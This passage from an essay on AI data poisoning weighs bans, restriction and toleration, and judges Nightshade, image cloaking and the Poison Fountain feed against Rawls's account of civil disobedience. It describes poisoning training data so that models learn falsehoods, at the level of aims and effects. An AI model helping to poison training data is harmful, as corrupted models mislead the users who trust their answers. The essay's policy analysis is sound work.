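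These forms work best together. A safe harbour would reassure artists, and platforms could handle routine disputes, leaving the courts to deal with triggers and with falsehoods that injure somebody.

### The case for a ban

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* sympathises with artists but argues that poisoning can hurt people they have no quarrel with. It is mainly concerned with the AI systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets and have fewer security checks than commercial chatbots. *Distributed Denial of Science* studied indirect poisoning and does not advocate it "under any circumstances". Neither proposes a law, but supporters of a ban could use their arguments.

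Supporters of a ban can also point out how hard it is to tell protest from attack. Wilkowski notes that one common definition of AI poisoning leaves out the attacker's motive, and Mihai warns that techniques developed to protect art could corrupt medical or financial data. Even under a ban, however, courts would still have to judge motives. The web is full of mistakes and jokes, and a court could only distinguish them from poison by asking whether the person who posted them meant a model to learn something wrong.

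Another argument for a ban is that the public increasingly depends on AI models and trusts them too much. This is a strong reason to forbid dangerous falsehoods, but restriction already forbids them. A ban would add safety only by also stopping cloaks, crawler traps and Nightshade, none of which is known to have harmed a user through a trained model.

### Who a ban would catch

Poison Fountain would be an obvious target but could be hard to shut down. Because a single developer runs the service, a court order against its hosting company could cut off every website that relies on it. But Zhang and colleagues report that the developer also offers a copy of the feed through Tor, a network that hides a server's location. A developer outside the court's reach could also open a new address. The website owners who use the service may be easier to identify, but they could live in dozens of countries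 with different laws.

Artists are much easier to find than saboteurs, since they sign their work and some, like Zakuga, talk to reporters about the tools they use. In 15 Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, image cloaking accounted for 616 of the 828 actions that involved cloaking, poisoning or crawler traps. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a ban without an exception would apply mostly to people who alter their own pictures, while the most determined saboteurs would stay anonymous.

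Prosecutors could promise to leave harmless artists alone, but a cautious artist might not trust that promise and might stop cloaking her work or stop posting it. A blanket ban would also stop people from using Silverer on their own photos, unless legislators added an exception. With enough exceptions, the ban would become a form of restriction.

### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Some defenders of poisoning accept that it may be illegal but argue that it can still be right. In April 2026, three Monash University researchers made this case in an article republished by Stuff. They compare poisoners to Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat under Alabama's segregation laws, and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. They write that poisoning "may constitute ethical civil disobedience" if AI companies harm people's privacy, copyright or jobs with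 the state's approval.

The researchers quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system. But in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls adds that it strengthens just institutions when people use it "with due restraint and sound judgment". He defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who take part appeal to the majority's sense of justice, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences.

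Rawls also holds that civil disobedience should respond to a serious and clear injustice, ideally a violation of basic liberties, and only after normal political appeals have failed. If many groups have equally good grounds, they may have to coordinate so that their combined protests don't undermine the constitution. He also acknowledges that innocent people could be injured. The table applies his main conditions to an artist who says openly that she uses Nightshade, and to the makers of Poison Fountain.

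| Rawls's condition | Artist who is open about using Nightshade | Poison Fountain's makers |
|---|---|---|
| Acts openly, with fair notice | Mostly, even if she doesn't list the pictures | Partly: they publish their aims but hide their names |
| Accepts the legal consequences | Yes, if she would answer a charge | No sign of it |
| Appeals to the majority's sense of justice | Yes, if she explains what she wants changed | Doubtful |
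| Protests against a serious and clear injustice | Disputed | Disputed |
| Has tried normal appeals | Partly, since lawsuits and bills are still in progress | Doubtful |
| Avoids injuring innocent people | Doubtful, though one artist does little damage | No |

An artist who poisons her work fits Rawls's account of civil disobedience fairly well, but her complaint may be of the wrong kind. Rawls would leave most economic disputes to ordinary politics, because reasonable people disagree about them and self-interest is hard to rule out. An artist who objects to losing income therefore has a weaker case than one who objects that nobody asked for her consent. Rawls also writes that civil disobedience may warn, but "is not itself a threat", which excludes artists who use poison to push up the price of a licence.

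Poison Fountain more clearly fails to qualify as civil disobedience. The member who called it a weapon also said that nobody can stop the spread of AI, according to Futurism. This is closer to what Rawls calls militant action, which he distinguishes from civil disobedience because the militant has given up on persuading the majority. Rawls thinks militant action is sometimes justified, but he doesn't offer a theory of when.

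### Whether secrecy rules it out

Many philosophers find Rawls too strict about openness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes critics who reject advance notice because it lets the authorities prevent the protest. Some of them accept secret acts if the person takes responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about US surveillance. Others doubt that anyone should have to accept punishment when the sentence could be very long. Some US hacking offences carry ten years or more.

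These arguments help the artist, who can hide which pictures she has poisoned and still say that she poisoned some. They help Poison Fountain's makers only if the makers come forward later. The makers reportedly work for large US AI companies, so they may also fear for their jobs.

The best defence of lasting anonymity is Edyvane and Kulenovic's *Disruptive Disobedience* (2017). They discuss Aaron Swartz, an activist who secretly downloaded 4.8 million research articles, and hackers who took websites offline. They reject fear of punishment as an excuse here, because the activists could have protested openly at little risk. But they argue that secret lawbreaking can be justified when it directly undermines a practice that shuts citizens out of things they need for full citizenship, such as education, shelter or public spaces. Secrecy is acceptable in that case because the activists aim to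 end the practice, which doesn't require persuading anyone.

Poisoning fits this theory poorly. Scraping may cost illustrators income, but it doesn't normally take away the things on that list, and many creators have been able to make themselves heard through lawsuits and strikes. Poisoning also affects more than the scraping it opposes. The Monash researchers concede that because people trust AI too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. Their hotel example has the same problem, since the salt ends up in a guest's coffee. The guest tastes it at once, but someone who gets a poisoned answer may never notice.

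Breaking the law can be justified even when it doesn't count as civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a growing literature on "uncivil disobedience", such as sabotage and anonymous hacking, which philosophers judge case by case. But even if they judged poisoning to be justified, it wouldn't follow that it should be legal. Rawls's theory assumes that protesters expect a penalty, so it supports a light sentence for an artist who comes forward more than a rule that lets everyone poison data in secret.

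### Comparing the three rules

| | Toleration | Restriction | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for creators | Highest: any alteration on their own pages | High: cloaks, traps and Nightshade, after an opt-out | Low: withdrawal and blocking, unless the law exempts cloaks |
| Safety for users | Lowest: plausible falsehoods allowed | Better: no dangerous falsehoods or triggers | Slightly better in theory, but anonymous services may continue |
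| Cost of enforcement | Low | Moderate: courts check the site, the opt-out and the content | High: many more cases, including harmless ones |
| Incentive to seek consent | Weak | Weak, but rewards developers who respect opt-outs | None from poisoning |

The incentive to respect opt-outs is weak under every rule, since no AI company is known to have bought a licence because of poisoning. Restriction could still strengthen it a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that poisoned pages would cost a developer $500,000 if it scraped everything, and that $200,000 of this came from pages without an opt-out. Under toleration, respecting opt-outs would save the developer $300,000. If restriction led all the poisoners to add opt-outs, respecting them would save the full $500,000. If the poisoners without opt-outs stopped poisoning instead, the saving would stay at $300,000, but a developer that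 respected opt-outs would no longer suffer any damage.

Restriction best balances creators' protection with users' safety. Compared with toleration, it makes users safer while taking away very little that protects creators' work. A ban takes much more from creators but makes users only slightly safer, because restriction already forbids the most dangerous kinds of poison. Someone who expects artists to organise huge Nightshade campaigns could reasonably prefer a ban with an exception for cloaking.

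### How better remedies would change the choice

Creators would need poison less if they could enforce an opt-out, because a large enough legal risk alone makes a licence worth buying. But artists would first have to find out who had used their work. Nanda reports that Zhang Jingna and Heft, the scraper who apologised, are now building a tool called Lantern to help artists find scraped copies.

Disclosure laws could help too, but they are hard to write. In June 2026, California's legislature was considering A.B. 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in Techdirt that nobody can comply, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works. He expects the bill to strengthen the largest companies. Legislators could require something simpler,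 such as a record of which pages a developer collected, when, and what opt-out applied at the time. A small developer's crawler could log this automatically.

Reliably identifying crawlers would mainly reduce the harm to bystanders. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a crawler signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a key that the crawler's operator has published. A site could then give archives and search engines the real page and block AI companies that hadn't paid. The standard doesn't address scrapers that pose as ordinary visitors, but registration walls might help. Singapore's privacy regulator said in July 2026 that developers may scrape publicly available data without consent, but must assess carefully whether personal data behind a login or paywall still counts as public.

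Licensing, perhaps through platforms or joint ventures, would give developers a lawful way to get the work they want. If licensing and enforceable opt-outs both worked, the argument for Nightshade would be much weaker, and legislators could reasonably forbid any poison meant to damage what a model learns from other people's work. A restriction passed now could set a date to review that question. Cloaking should stay legal even then, because hobbyists like those who scraped Cara and criminals who make deepfakes are unlikely to ask for a licence.
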